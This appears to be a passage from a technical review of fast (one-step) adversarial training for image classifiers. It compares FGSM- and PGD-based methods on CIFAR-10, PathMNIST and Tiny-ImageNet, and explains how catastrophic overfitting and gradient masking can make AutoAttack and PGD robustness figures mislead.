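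| Method | Forward / backward passes | Memory | AutoAttack, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack, PathMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, random start | 2 / 2 | 1× | 42.48% | 1.03% |
| N-FGSM | 2 / 2 | 1× | 43.95% | 1.90% |
| GradAlign | 3 / 2 | about 3× | 42.49% | 0.77% |
| ELLE | 3 / 2 | 3× | 40.63% | 34.60% |
| NuAT | 4 / 2 | about 3× | 45.90% | 10.43% |
| AAER | 2 / 2 | 1× | 43.96% | 1.89% |
| ZeroGrad | 2 / 2 | 1× | 43.05% | 1.21% |
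| MultiGrad | 2 / 2, attack on 3 copies | 3× | 43.33% | 24.94% |
| ATAS | 2 / 2 | 1× plus stored data | 37.25% | 0.94% |
| SORA | 2 / 2 | 1× | 43.83% | 35.54% |
| PGD-2 | 3 / 3 | 1× | 42.30% | 40.84% |

(The count of passes understates GradAlign's cost, because differentiating a gradient takes longer than an ordinary backward pass.)

On CIFAR-10, seven of the ten one-step methods score between 42% and 44%, so there is little reason to choose between these seven based on robustness. On PathMNIST, six of the ten score below 2%.

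Changing a method's settings sometimes helps. Halving N-FGSM's step size nearly doubled its accuracy under PGD-10 on PathMNIST but lowered it from 48.73% to 39.84% on CIFAR-10. A user would therefore have to search for settings again for each new dataset.

Searching for the right settings quickly uses up the time that one-step training saves. A two-pass method takes a quarter as many passes per update as PGD-7, so four trial runs take as long as one PGD-7 run with the same number of epochs. Teymourian and colleagues argue that a method shouldn't count as fast if it needs several runs to find its settings.

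Pan's method shows how much time tuning can take. Pan chose its nuclear-norm weight by trial, settling on 4.0 for CIFAR-10, 1.25 for CIFAR-100 and 1.0 for Tiny-ImageNet. The CIFAR-100 results list 28 runs besides the final four. At about an hour each, those 28 runs would take as long as roughly 15 PGD runs. Some only repeated a setting with another seed, so a user could manage with fewer, but even two trial runs would cancel the time saved over a single PGD run.

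This argument has limits. Someone who trains many networks on the same data can reuse one search for all of them. A method may also tolerate a wider range of settings than its critics suggest. Teymourian and colleagues say that ELLE's best settings for CIFAR-10 and PathMNIST don't overlap. But in their own results, increasing its weight from 1,000 to 4,000 lowered the score by only 0.83 points on CIFAR-10 and raised it by 2.56 on PathMNIST, so one value would work for both.

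Multi-step methods can need retuning too. TRADES, a ten-step method, penalizes differences between a network's outputs on clean and perturbed images. Teymourian and colleagues used it to train four convolutional networks on PathMNIST with the settings recommended for CIFAR-10, and two of the networks each assigned every image to a single class.

Ordinary PGD was more dependable, even with only two steps. PGD-2 takes one more pass per update than FGSM, and it was more robust on PathMNIST than any one-step method in the table. On CIFAR-10 it was 1.5 points less robust than SORA but had nearly 4 points more clean accuracy. If nobody has tested the one-step remedies on a new dataset, adding a second attack step may take less time than searching for the right settings.

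## Do slower attacks produce more robust classifiers?

Slower attacks produce more robust classifiers, but at the usual radius of 8/255 the difference is small. In the best-controlled comparison so far, PGD training took about 3.5 times as long as a simple one-step method and produced classifiers that were 1 to 3 percentage points more robust. The strongest one-step methods come within about half a point of PGD. At larger radii, PGD produces clearly more robust classifiers than one-step methods.

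### A comparison under equal conditions

Scores from different papers are hard to compare because a larger network, longer training or extra images can make a method look better. Pan and Yao removed these differences in the FastAT Benchmark. They rewrote about twenty methods in a single codebase and trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and the closely related PreActResNet-18 on Tiny-ImageNet. Every run used 100 epochs and the same optimiser, learning-rate schedule, batch size, and random crops and flips. They ran each method three times with different random seeds. Pan, who reuses this setup, gives the perturbation radius as 8/255.

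For every method, Pan and Yao also held back 1,000 training images (2,000 for Tiny-ImageNet), measured accuracy on them under PGD-10 during training, and kept the version of the network with the best score. A run that collapses late can therefore still return a robust network from before the collapse.

The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack, with the standard deviation across the three seeds. The memory figures show peak use on Tiny-ImageNet. FGSM-RS-CS is a random-start method designed to make the training loss change more smoothly.

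| Training method | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) | Tiny-ImageNet (%) | Seconds, CIFAR-10 | Seconds, Tiny-ImageNet | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, weight averaging | 50.49 ± 0.15 | 26.90 ± 0.17 | 19.77 ± 0.16 | 7,027 | 28,573 | 4.56 |
| PGD, no averaging | 44.33 ± 0.08 | 21.44 ± 0.23 | 17.04 ± 0.08 | 6,954 | 28,575 | 4.47 |
| NuAT | 50.10 ± 0.18 | 14.41 ± 3.29 | 10.20 ± 0.44 | 2,937 | 15,309 | 6.58 |
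| LIET | 49.99 ± 0.15 | 26.64 ± 0.13 | 19.88 ± 0.09 | 2,605 | 11,463 | 4.61 |
| FGSM-PGI | 49.89 ± 0.08 | 26.29 ± 0.16 | 19.55 ± 0.11 | 2,647 | 11,200 | 18.57 |
| FGSM-RS-CS | 48.64 ± 0.38 | 26.20 ± 0.26 | 18.74 ± 0.11 | 1,824 | 10,000 | 6.64 |
| GradAlign | 47.99 ± 0.62 | 25.37 ± 0.14 | 17.87 ± 0.19 | 5,612 | 35,944 | 6.76 |
| N-FGSM | 47.77 ± 0.41 | 24.86 ± 0.46 | 18.79 ± 0.08 | 1,941 | 8,163 | 4.56 |
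| "Free" | 44.34 ± 0.17 | 21.76 ± 0.25 | 13.51 ± 0.12 | 1,979 | 8,293 | 4.57 |
| FGSM, random start | 43.09 ± 5.33 | 21.42 ± 2.24 | 16.33 ± 0.67 | 1,902 | 8,129 | 4.56 |
| Plain FGSM | 37.28 ± 0.30 | 16.62 ± 0.54 | 14.87 ± 3.77 | 1,996 | 8,109 | 4.56 |

N-FGSM changes only the attack and adds no penalty to the loss, so comparing it with averaged PGD comes closest to isolating the effect of a slower attack. PGD is ahead by 2.7 points on CIFAR-10, 2.0 on CIFAR-100 and 1.0 on Tiny-ImageNet.

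"Free" training does much worse here than in its original tests, where it matched PGD-7. It is about 6 points behind averaged PGD on CIFAR-10 and less robust than plain FGSM on Tiny-ImageNet.

### Do one-step methods surpass PGD?

Pan and Yao conclude that well-designed one-step methods can match or surpass PGD. The outcome depends mostly on weight averaging, which uses the running average of the weights as the final model. On CIFAR-10, 14 of the 18 one-step methods in the benchmark beat PGD without averaging. None beats PGD with averaging on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, and only LIET does on Tiny-ImageNet.

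The averaged PGD row is the right comparison, because the one-step methods seem to use averaging too. Pan and Yao say they applied averaging to every method, although they also list PGD without it. Their memory figures suggest that unaveraged PGD is the only exception. It uses 0.09 gigabytes less than averaged PGD on both CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, which would fit the absence of a second copy of the weights, while plain FGSM uses exactly as much as averaged PGD. Pan also says that averaging rescued the benchmark's FGSM network. Some fast methods included averaging from the start. For example, Pan, Li and Yao used it in the original experiments for *Adversarial Initialization with Universal Adversarial Perturbation*, with the same decay rate as the benchmark, 0.9995.

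If averaging is the only difference between the two PGD rows, it adds 6.2 points on CIFAR-10, more than twice PGD's gain over N-FGSM. If we compared an averaged one-step network with an unaveraged PGD network, we would therefore wrongly attribute the improvement from averaging to the one-step attack.

LIET's lead over PGD on Tiny-ImageNet is also very narrow, at 0.11 points, which is less than the standard deviation of PGD's three runs. LIET is the best of many one-step methods with noisy scores, so its high score is probably partly due to luck. Still, matching PGD in less than half the time is a good result.

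The best evidence that PGD can be surpassed comes from Pan's method with weight resets. Under the same protocol, it ties with averaged PGD on CIFAR-10 and leads by 0.25 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.70 on Tiny-ImageNet. It takes roughly half the time on the CIFAR datasets. However, Pan tuned the penalty weights separately for each dataset and took the PGD scores from the benchmark without retraining.

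NuAT, FGSM-PGI and Pan's method all penalise differences between the network's outputs, while the PGD runs have no such penalty, so these results don't show that the one-step attack itself is as good as PGD. A fairer test would give PGD the same penalties and the same amount of tuning.

PGD with averaging is also more accurate on clean images than every one-step method in the table, on all three datasets. Its lead over LIET is largest on CIFAR-100, where PGD classifies 57.62% of clean images correctly and LIET 50.47%. FGSM-PGI comes much closer to PGD there, at 56.61%. On CIFAR-10, Pan's four runs average 79.7% on clean images, compared with 82.4% for PGD.

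Some one-step methods instead give up robustness for clean accuracy. GAT, a forerunner of NuAT by the same group, reaches 85.10% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 49.15% under AutoAttack. Its clean accuracy is 2.7 points higher than that of averaged PGD and its robustness is 1.3 points lower, a trade some users would prefer. On CIFAR-100, GAT gains 7.9 points of clean accuracy but loses 4.8 points of robustness.

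Networks trained in different ways mostly resist attacks on the same images. Pan ranked 500 images by how well they survived AutoAttack on each of 16 healthy networks, and the rankings had an average Kendall correlation of 0.82, where 1 means identical order. Much of this agreement is unsurprising, because ranking the images by how hard they are to classify without an attack gave a correlation of 0.79. A collapsed network reached 0.386. So there is little sign that healthy training methods produce different kinds of robustness to AutoAttack.

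### Time, memory and reliability

On CIFAR-10, LIET takes 37% as long as PGD and N-FGSM takes 28% as long. On Tiny-ImageNet, the figures are 40% and 29%. Small differences in time between the fast methods mean little. For example, AAER does everything N-FGSM does and also computes a penalty, yet its recorded time on CIFAR-100 is 16% shorter (1,731 seconds against 2,063). FGSM-RS-CS is the fastest method on CIFAR-10, but by less than 16%, and it takes 23% longer than N-FGSM on Tiny-ImageNet.

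Pan and Yao don't state how many steps their PGD attack takes in training, but the times suggest seven. PGD-7 takes four times as many passes per update as FGSM, and PGD-10 would take 5.5 times as many. The measured ratio of times is 3.5 on both CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. This should be somewhat below the ratio of passes, because each run includes work that doesn't depend on the training attack, such as testing on the held-out images.

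GradAlign hardly counts as fast in this comparison. On Tiny-ImageNet it takes 26% longer than PGD and is 1.9 points less robust.

The benchmark compares methods after the same number of epochs, not the same training time. PGD may need fewer epochs, as it did in Wong and colleagues' experiments. Running PGD for 30 of the 100 epochs would take about 2,100 seconds, roughly as long as a full run of N-FGSM. Comparing the two at that point would better show how much a slower attack helps when training time is fixed.

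High memory use rules out some methods before training time does. FGSM-PGI uses 18.57 gigabytes on Tiny-ImageNet, four times as much as PGD, because it stores perturbations for the training images. LIET trains classifiers that are about as robust and uses 4.61 gigabytes.

The spread between seeds shows which methods occasionally collapse. ELLE averages 32.46% on CIFAR-10 with a standard deviation of 25.27 points. Two runs at about 47% and one at about 3% would give almost exactly these figures, so one of the three probably failed. FGSM with a random start also has a large standard deviation, 5.33 points. Averaged PGD's is at most 0.17 points on all three datasets, and LIET and FGSM-PGI are just as consistent.

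Methods that perform similarly on one dataset can differ widely on another. NuAT was the most robust one-step method on CIFAR-10 but the least robust on CIFAR-100, and on Tiny-ImageNet it scored more than 9 points below averaged PGD. GAT and FGSM-PCO were also within 2 points of PGD on CIFAR-10 but more than 8 points behind on Tiny-ImageNet. Pan and Yao say that the rankings are broadly preserved across datasets, but these exceptions are large. PGD did well on all three datasets and, unlike NuAT, has no penalty weight to retune.

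### How many steps are enough?

Most of PGD's benefit at a radius of 8/255 comes from its first two steps. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained the same network with one, two and ten steps on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, with five seeds each and no early stopping. They tested with 50-step PGD from 10 random starts.

| Training attack | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SVHN, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | SVHN, 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
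| FGSM, random start | 45.10% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 47.58% | 42.08% | 28.88% | 24.04% |
| PGD-2 | 48.43% | 47.28% | 9.92% | 14.30% |
| PGD-2 with GradAlign | 47.76% | 47.02% | 29.80% | 31.26% |
| PGD-10 | 50.04% | 52.08% | 33.24% | 38.32% |

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the second step takes one more pass than FGSM and adds 3.3 points. The next eight steps add only 1.6 points, or 0.2 each. On SVHN, the same eight steps add 4.8 points, so returns diminish more slowly there. The SVHN difference is also better evidence, because Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested robustness on 1,000 images. With that sample, a single score of about 50% has a standard error of 1.6 points, about the same size as the CIFAR-10 gain.

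PGD-2 also competes well with the more complicated fast methods. It beats GradAlign on both datasets at 8/255. PGD-2 takes three passes per update, 1.5 times as many as FGSM, while GradAlign takes about three times as long as FGSM. On networks of similar size, YOPO-5-3 takes five full passes and reaches only 44.72%, even on a weaker, single-start test.

Going from seven to ten steps seems to gain little. Wong and colleagues' PGD-7 network, trained with a very similar setup, reached 50.69% in the same kind of test, slightly higher than PGD-10 in the table, whose runs had a standard deviation of 0.79 points. Going from 10 to 20 steps would raise the number of passes per update from 11 to 21. If each extra step added no more than 0.2 points, the gain per step seen between two and ten steps on CIFAR-10, the ten extra steps would add at most 2 points.

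Comparisons of step counts can mislead if the step size is wrong. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained three versions of PGD-2 at 8/255:

| Version of PGD-2 | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random start, steps of ε/2 | 45.06% |
| Random start, steps of ε | 48.07% |
| Zero start, steps of ε/2 | 48.43% |

The first version probably does badly because it can't always reach the edge of the allowed set. Two steps of $\epsilon/2$ cover a distance of $\epsilon$, which is just enough to reach the edge from zero. But an entry that starts at a random point between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$ may need to travel up to $2\epsilon$. Even if both steps go in the same direction, only half of the entries can reach the edge. Two steps of $\epsilon$ remove this problem because they cover $2\epsilon$.

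A poorly tuned multi-step baseline makes a fast method look better than it is. "You Only Propagate Once" reported 32.51% robust accuracy for training with three-step PGD. Andriushchenko and Flammarion obtained 16 points more with two steps and a stronger test. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest the step size as one reason for the difference. Another is their learning-rate schedule, which ends training early enough to help avoid catastrophic overfitting.

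### Larger radii

The advantage of a slow attack grows with the radius. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments on CIFAR-10, extra steps add almost no robustness up to a radius of 6/255, but at 16/255 training with FGSM and a random start fails completely, while training with PGD-10 keeps 33.24% robust accuracy. This is consistent with the error of the linear approximation, which roughly quadruples when the radius doubles.

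Stopping training before the collapse only partly helps FGSM. When both methods use early stopping, FGSM with a random start is still about 8 points behind PGD-10 at 16/255. Since PGD-10 doesn't need early stopping and does better without it, the practical difference is about 11 points. Early stopping also often lowers clean accuracy a lot, because it returns a network that hasn't finished learning.

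Two steps are no longer reliable at this radius. PGD-2 averages 9.92% with a standard deviation of 14 points, which means some runs collapsed and others didn't. Adding the GradAlign penalty stabilises it at 29.80%. The penalty brings no benefit at 8/255, where PGD-2 already works, so it seems to prevent collapse rather than improve results generally.

Gradient penalties alone don't replace the extra steps either. Andriushchenko and Flammarion combined FGSM with three gradient penalties at 16/255. GradAlign did best, with 28.88% robust accuracy. A penalty on the change in the gradient along the FGSM step reached 25.38%, and one on the gradient's length reached 13.64% but varied widely between runs. PGD-10 beat GradAlign by more than 4 points and had slightly higher clean accuracy (60.28% against 58.46%).

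Newer one-step methods have not clearly closed this gap. In Teymourian and colleagues' 2026 experiments, N-FGSM scored 29.23% at 16/255 under a ten-step test. PGD-10 scored higher, 33.24%, on a much harder test, although the two research groups trained their networks differently. Researchers still treat large radii as an open problem. Zareapoor and Shamsolmoali (2025), in *Rethinking Fast Adversarial Training*, find that catastrophic overfitting is especially severe at large radii and link it to abrupt fluctuations in the loss. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training*, report that the loss of clean accuracy becomes more severe as the radius grows.

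None of this matters once the radius is large enough. At 32/255, FGSM with GradAlign still doesn't collapse, but the network correctly classifies only 23.07% of clean images and 12.93% of perturbed ones, compared with 10% for always guessing the same class.

### Can a stronger attack make training worse?

Training for too long can reduce robustness even when the attack works well. Rice, Wong and Kolter drew attention to this in 2020 and called it robust overfitting. Robust accuracy keeps rising on the training images but gradually falls on test images. Catastrophic overfitting, by contrast, destroys robustness to PGD on the training images too.

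Andriushchenko and Flammarion checked whether preventing catastrophic overfitting also prevents robust overfitting. They trained networks with FGSM and GradAlign for different lengths of time, starting at 30 epochs. None of the networks overfitted catastrophically, but longer training made them slightly less robust and slightly more accurate on clean images. So robust overfitting also occurs with single-step attacks, and using a weaker attack doesn't prevent it.

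Long training without averaging complicates comparisons between fast and slow attacks. After 100 epochs, Pan and Yao's unaveraged PGD network had 3 points more clean accuracy than the averaged one and 6 points less robustness. It scored 46.31% under 50-step PGD, while Andriushchenko and Flammarion's PGD-10 networks, trained for only 30 epochs, scored about 50% under a harder version of that test. The networks and schedules differ, so this isn't proof, but it suggests that long training without averaging makes PGD look weaker than it is, even when the best version is chosen on held-out images.

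A strong attack may also be too difficult for a network early in training. Jingfeng Zhang and colleagues proposed friendly adversarial training for this reason in 2020. Their attack runs PGD on each image but stops soon after the network misclassifies it, so the network trains on perturbations just past the boundary between classes. This can also save time, because an image that is easily misclassified needs few steps.

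Results at large radii give this concern some support. On SVHN, Andriushchenko and Flammarion had to increase the radius gradually from zero over the first five epochs, for every method, to keep networks from assigning all images to one class. Even so, all five runs of "free" training at a radius of 12/255 produced networks that did this, with 18.50% accuracy on both clean and perturbed images.

On CIFAR-10 at the usual radius of 8/255, going from two attack steps to ten lowered clean accuracy only from 82.15% to 81.88%. Going from FGSM with a random start to PGD-2 had a larger effect, lowering it from 84.32% to 82.15%. Stopping a ten-step attack early would therefore do little to preserve clean accuracy in this setting.

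Training can also begin with a weak attack and switch to a stronger one. In 2019, Wang and colleagues suggested using FGSM first and multi-step PGD later, because their analysis indicated that the inner maximisation needs to be solved accurately mainly towards the end of training. FGSM suits the early phase because the loss is still nearly linear around the images. Andriushchenko and Flammarion considered the savings limited, since in the worst case such a schedule takes as long as multi-step training.

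Starting with plain FGSM saves little computation, because the switch to PGD-7 has to come before the collapse. In Pan's runs, the collapse came at epochs 19 to 21 of 100. Using FGSM for the first 18 epochs and PGD-7 for the other 82 would take 13.5% fewer passes than using PGD-7 throughout (692 for every 800). A one-step method that doesn't collapse could be used for longer. Using N-FGSM for the first half of training would save 37.5% of the passes.

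## How can a robustness figure mislead?

A robustness figure misleads when harmful perturbations exist but the test attack doesn't find them. The risk is greatest for classifiers trained on a weak attack. A network can learn to make that attack fail without becoming robust, and it will still score well when tested with the same attack. Adding steps to the test attack isn't always enough, because the extra steps follow the same misleading gradients. The test therefore needs an attack that is both stronger than the training attack and different from it.

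### Gradient masking

Gradient masking makes a network look robust by misleading attacks that rely on gradients. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a major machine learning conference and found that seven relied on a form of it. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes three ways in which a defence can cause it:

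- The defence includes an operation without a useful derivative, such as rounding, so the gradient is missing or wrong.
- The defence randomises the network or the input, so the gradient changes from one pass to the next.
- The defence feeds the output of one network evaluation into another, many times over, so the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or grows out of control.

One-step training can cause gradient masking even in a network without a component that obscures gradients. If the network collapses during training, its loss becomes too curved for a single gradient to indicate where the loss is high.

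Athalye and colleagues also listed warning signs. An attack is probably failing if:

- one step does more damage than several;
- a black-box attack, which uses only the network's outputs, does more damage than one that uses gradients;
- random sampling finds errors that a gradient attack missed;
- a larger radius doesn't make the attack more successful;
- accuracy stays above zero even with no limit on the perturbation.

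The failed FGSM network from Teymourian and colleagues showed the fourth sign, since it resisted FGSM far better at a perturbation size of 5/255 than at 3/255. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) treats it as strong evidence of gradient masking when black-box attacks succeed where gradient attacks fail.

But a network can show none of these five signs and still have masked gradients. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) studied defences that inject random noise into the network and concluded that the signs don't cover every case.

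### What each part of AutoAttack catches

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which was designed to work without tuning. AutoAttack combines four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all four fail.

**Auto-PGD with cross-entropy** addresses badly chosen step sizes. With a fixed step size, PGD's loss usually stops rising after a few steps, so running it longer achieves little. Auto-PGD starts with steps of $2\epsilon$ and checks its progress at set points. It halves the step size and resumes from the best point so far if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving.

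**Auto-PGD with a different loss** addresses overconfident networks. As the probability of the correct class approaches 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy approaches zero. PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so a small gradient does no harm until the computer rounds it to exactly zero. A network can cause this just by multiplying all its logits by a large number, which doesn't change any of its answers. Croce and Hein's alternative is the difference of logits ratio (DLR),

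$$-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_y$ is the logit of the correct class, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. If the correct class has a logit of 10 and the next two have 7 and 4, the loss is $-3/6=-0.5$. Multiplying every logit by 100 leaves it at −0.5. AutoAttack uses a variant that pushes the image towards one chosen wrong class, and repeats the attack for nine wrong classes.

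The fast adaptive boundary (FAB) attack searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the network's prediction. It uses the gradients of the logits instead of the loss, and often works on networks with masked gradients.

Square Attack uses no gradients, so it is the main safeguard when gradients are useless. It tries up to 5,000 random changes to square patches of the image and keeps those that bring the network closer to an error.

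Croce and Hein's results include three CIFAR-10 networks, from Atzmon and colleagues (2019), Xiao and colleagues (2020) and Chan and colleagues (2020), on which different parts failed. The table shows accuracy under each part, with Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained network for comparison.

| Network | Clean | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
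| Atzmon and colleagues | 81.30% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
| Xiao and colleagues | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
| Chan and colleagues | 93.79% | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |

The cross-entropy attack almost completely failed on the first network, but dividing the logits by a constant alone made ordinary PGD far more effective. On the second network, FAB found no errors, and Square Attack outperformed every gradient attack. That network's combined score is lower than its score under any single attack because the attacks succeed on different images.

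AutoAttack gave a lower robustness figure than the one published for all but one of 49 networks, and the gap exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 of them. The drops were smaller for the fast methods, at 2.9 points for FGSM with a random start, 3.2 for YOPO and 4.7 for "free" training, compared with 3.0 for Mądry and colleagues' network. Even these drops can change conclusions. "Free" training had matched PGD-7 under 20-step PGD, but under AutoAttack it scored 41.47%, 2.6 points below Mądry and colleagues' network.

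### Cases in which PGD missed the problem

During the collapse that Pan recorded, accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86%, so anyone monitoring the run with that attack instead of PGD-10 would have seen an improvement.

The three steps of 2/255 cover at most 6/255, so from a zero start they can't reach the edge of the allowed set. That isn't the main problem, because Teymourian and colleagues' failed network had almost no accuracy under PGD even at 3/255, which is within that range. Pan suggests that short attacks stall in regions where the network is so confident that the loss is nearly flat, while longer attacks eventually get past them.

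Ten steps can be too few as well. One of ELLE's three CIFAR-10 runs in the FastAT Benchmark probably failed, judging by the wide spread of its AutoAttack scores. If we assume that the two healthy runs scored alike, we can estimate the scores under every attack from Pan and Yao's averages and standard deviations. (The table includes the CR attack, a cheaper test described below.)

| Test attack | Failed run (estimate) | Healthy runs (estimate) |
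|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 | 47% | 53% |
| PGD-20 | 42% | 52% |
| PGD-50 | 37% | 52% |
| CR attack | 25% | 47% |
| AutoAttack | 3% | 47% |

Under PGD-10, the failed run looks only slightly worse than the others. But its accuracy keeps falling as the attack takes more steps, while the accuracy of the healthy runs hardly changes.

SSAT is Kim, Lee and Lee's method of testing several points along the FGSM step. On CIFAR-10 it scored 52.40% under PGD-10 and 51.46% under PGD-50, so more PGD steps seemed unlikely to lower the score much further. But AutoAttack reduced it to 38.33%, with little difference between the three runs. SSAT was 5 points ahead of PGD training without weight averaging under PGD-50, but 6 points behind it under AutoAttack. Pan and Yao give only AutoAttack's combined score, so it isn't clear which of its four attacks caused the drop.

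PGD tests also slightly overstate the robustness of healthy one-step methods. Most lose 4 to 6 points on CIFAR-10 when the test changes from PGD-50 to AutoAttack, whereas PGD training with weight averaging loses 3.7. LIET leads averaged PGD by 1.8 points under PGD-50 but trails it by half a point under AutoAttack.

### How choosing the best checkpoint can hide a collapse

Pan and Yao keep the version of the network with the highest PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images. This rule can return a robust network from before a collapse, and the final score then doesn't show that training failed. The rule can also pick a masked network over an earlier robust one if the masked network scores higher under PGD-10.

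This happened in the failed run that Pan's reset rule can't detect. Its held-out score was 59.2%, higher than the 55% or so that Pan's healthy networks reach on test images, yet the selected network scored only 7.6% under AutoAttack. The training attack's direction still closely matched PGD's, with a cosine of 0.85, so comparing the two directions didn't reveal the failure either.

Pan attributes the difference to the network having memorised the distribution of the held-out images. This is hard to accept as it stands, because the network trained on neither the held-out nor the test images. Pan also used a weaker attack on the held-out images (PGD-10) than on the test images (PGD-50), which may account for much of the difference. Running PGD-50 on the held-out images would help to settle this.

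Clean accuracy would have revealed the problem without running an attack. It was 92.6% in this run, compared with 79% to 81% in healthy runs.

In another failed run, the selected network had 43.2% accuracy under PGD-10 on held-out images, and the cosine had fallen to 0.055. Pan gives the network's AutoAttack accuracy as 7.5% in one place and 15.14% in another. Pan suggests multiplying the PGD-10 score by the cosine when choosing a checkpoint. That would reduce this network's score to 2.4% and rule it out, but the network from the first run would still score 50.6%, so the rule wouldn't reliably reject that one.

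### A test procedure

Carlini and colleagues published a checklist for such tests in 2019. As *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises it, researchers should adapt attacks to the defence, use several different attacks and verify that each has converged. For a classifier trained with a fast method, the cases above suggest the following procedure:

1. **Log three accuracies after every epoch.** Measure clean, FGSM and PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images. Pan counts a run as collapsed if PGD-10 accuracy drops by more than 30 points in one epoch and stays below 10% for the next three, while FGSM accuracy remains above 30%. Investigate any sudden rise in clean accuracy, and any FGSM accuracy above clean accuracy, since an attack shouldn't help the network.
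2. **Vary the number of steps.** Compare PGD-10 with PGD-50 from several random starts. For most methods in the FastAT Benchmark, the 40 extra steps lower CIFAR-10 accuracy by about a point or less. A much larger drop means that ten steps were too few, and 50 may be too few as well. If accuracy rises, the attack is unreliable.
3. **Vary the radius.** Accuracy should keep falling as the radius grows, down to chance once the attacker can turn every picture uniformly grey. If it doesn't, the attack is failing.
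4. **Run all of AutoAttack on the whole test set.** On Pan's networks, the two Auto-PGD attacks alone came within 0.02 points of the full set, so they may be enough while choosing settings. The final test should include Square Attack in case the gradients are misleading.
5. **Adapt the attack to the defence.** If the network is random, average the gradient over several passes, as Croce and Hein do with 20. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test, so a good score doesn't remove the need for an attack aimed at the particular method.
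6. **Check the averaged network's batch normalisation.** Pan's averaged networks scored no better than chance until Pan recomputed these layers' statistics on 4,096 training images. A figure can therefore be too low as well as too high.
7. **Report every seed.** ELLE's average of 32% doesn't describe any of its likely runs.

Three seeds are common, but so few runs provide little evidence about rare collapses. If $n$ runs all succeed, the 95% upper bound on the collapse rate is $1-0.05^{1/n}$, which is 63% for three runs and 26% for ten. Bringing the bound below 10% takes 29 successful runs, or about 21 hours of training with LIET on CIFAR-10.

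### Cheaper tests and full robustness curves

AutoAttack can take 100 times as long as 20-step PGD, according to *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2022). Their own attack ranks the wrong classes and targets only the most promising ones. They report results comparable to AutoAttack's in 3% of the time. The attack in *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) instead saves time by learning good starting directions for each network and dropping images that seem hard to attack, which leaves more steps for the rest.

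The CR (constraint relaxation) attack, from a 2025 paper by Pan, Wu and colleagues, loosens the limit on the perturbation during the search and takes less compute than AutoAttack. The two attacks agree to within 0.2 points on all but three of the FastAT Benchmark's results. For PGD training without averaging on CIFAR-100, the CR attack found slightly more errors than AutoAttack (20.81% accuracy against 21.44%). The other two exceptions are more worrying because the CR attack missed errors that AutoAttack found. It measured ELLE's accuracy at 39.77% on CIFAR-10, 7 points above AutoAttack's figure, and NuAT's at 17.66% on CIFAR-100, 3 points above. Both methods were unstable on those datasets, so the CR attack was least accurate for the methods that most needed an accurate test.

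Another weakness is that a score at one radius may not hold at another. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) used AutoAttack to rank 20 CIFAR-10 networks at different ℓ2 radii, and 17 of them moved by at least five places. They combine attacks that search for the smallest perturbation of each image that causes a misclassification. The sizes of these perturbations give a curve of robust accuracy at every radius, while AutoAttack has to run again for each one.

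The method also lets users choose how many forward and backward passes to run on each image, from 4,000 to 12,000. More passes can only lower the curve, so if a new network's curve after 4,000 passes is already below an older network's curve after 12,000, the user can reject the new network without finishing the test.

The combination that Scionis and colleagues designed doesn't always need less computation than AutoAttack, which stops attacking an image once it finds an error. On 13 networks they had not used to design the combination, AutoAttack needed between 192 and 6,691 computations per image under the ℓ∞ norm, and it needed the most on the more robust networks. At the usual ℓ∞ radii, AutoAttack was also stronger by 0.2 points on average, even when the combination used 12,000 computations per image. The combination was stronger under the ℓ2 norm, by 1.5 points.

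The combination's main drawback for one-step training is that all its attacks follow gradients. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't faithfully test networks that mask their gradients, so a one-step-trained network would still need a black-box test such as Square Attack.

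## When is extra compute better spent elsewhere than on the attack?

On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, cutting the attack from ten steps to two frees enough compute to train on about 2.5 times as many images. According to a published scaling law, the extra images would add roughly 1.5 to 3 points of robust accuracy, while training with the weaker attack loses about 1.6 points. More images therefore seem to be a better use of compute than a stronger attack in short training runs, and about as good in long ones. The case for a one-step attack is much stronger when fine-tuning a network that is already robust.

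### What fewer attack steps would pay for

Training compute is roughly

$$(K+1)\times\text{cost of one pass}\times\text{number of examples seen},$$

where larger networks have more expensive passes. Going from ten steps to two lowers the first factor from 11 to 3. The same compute then pays for 3.7 times as many examples, a network that takes 3.7 times as much computation to run, or about 1.9 times as much of each.

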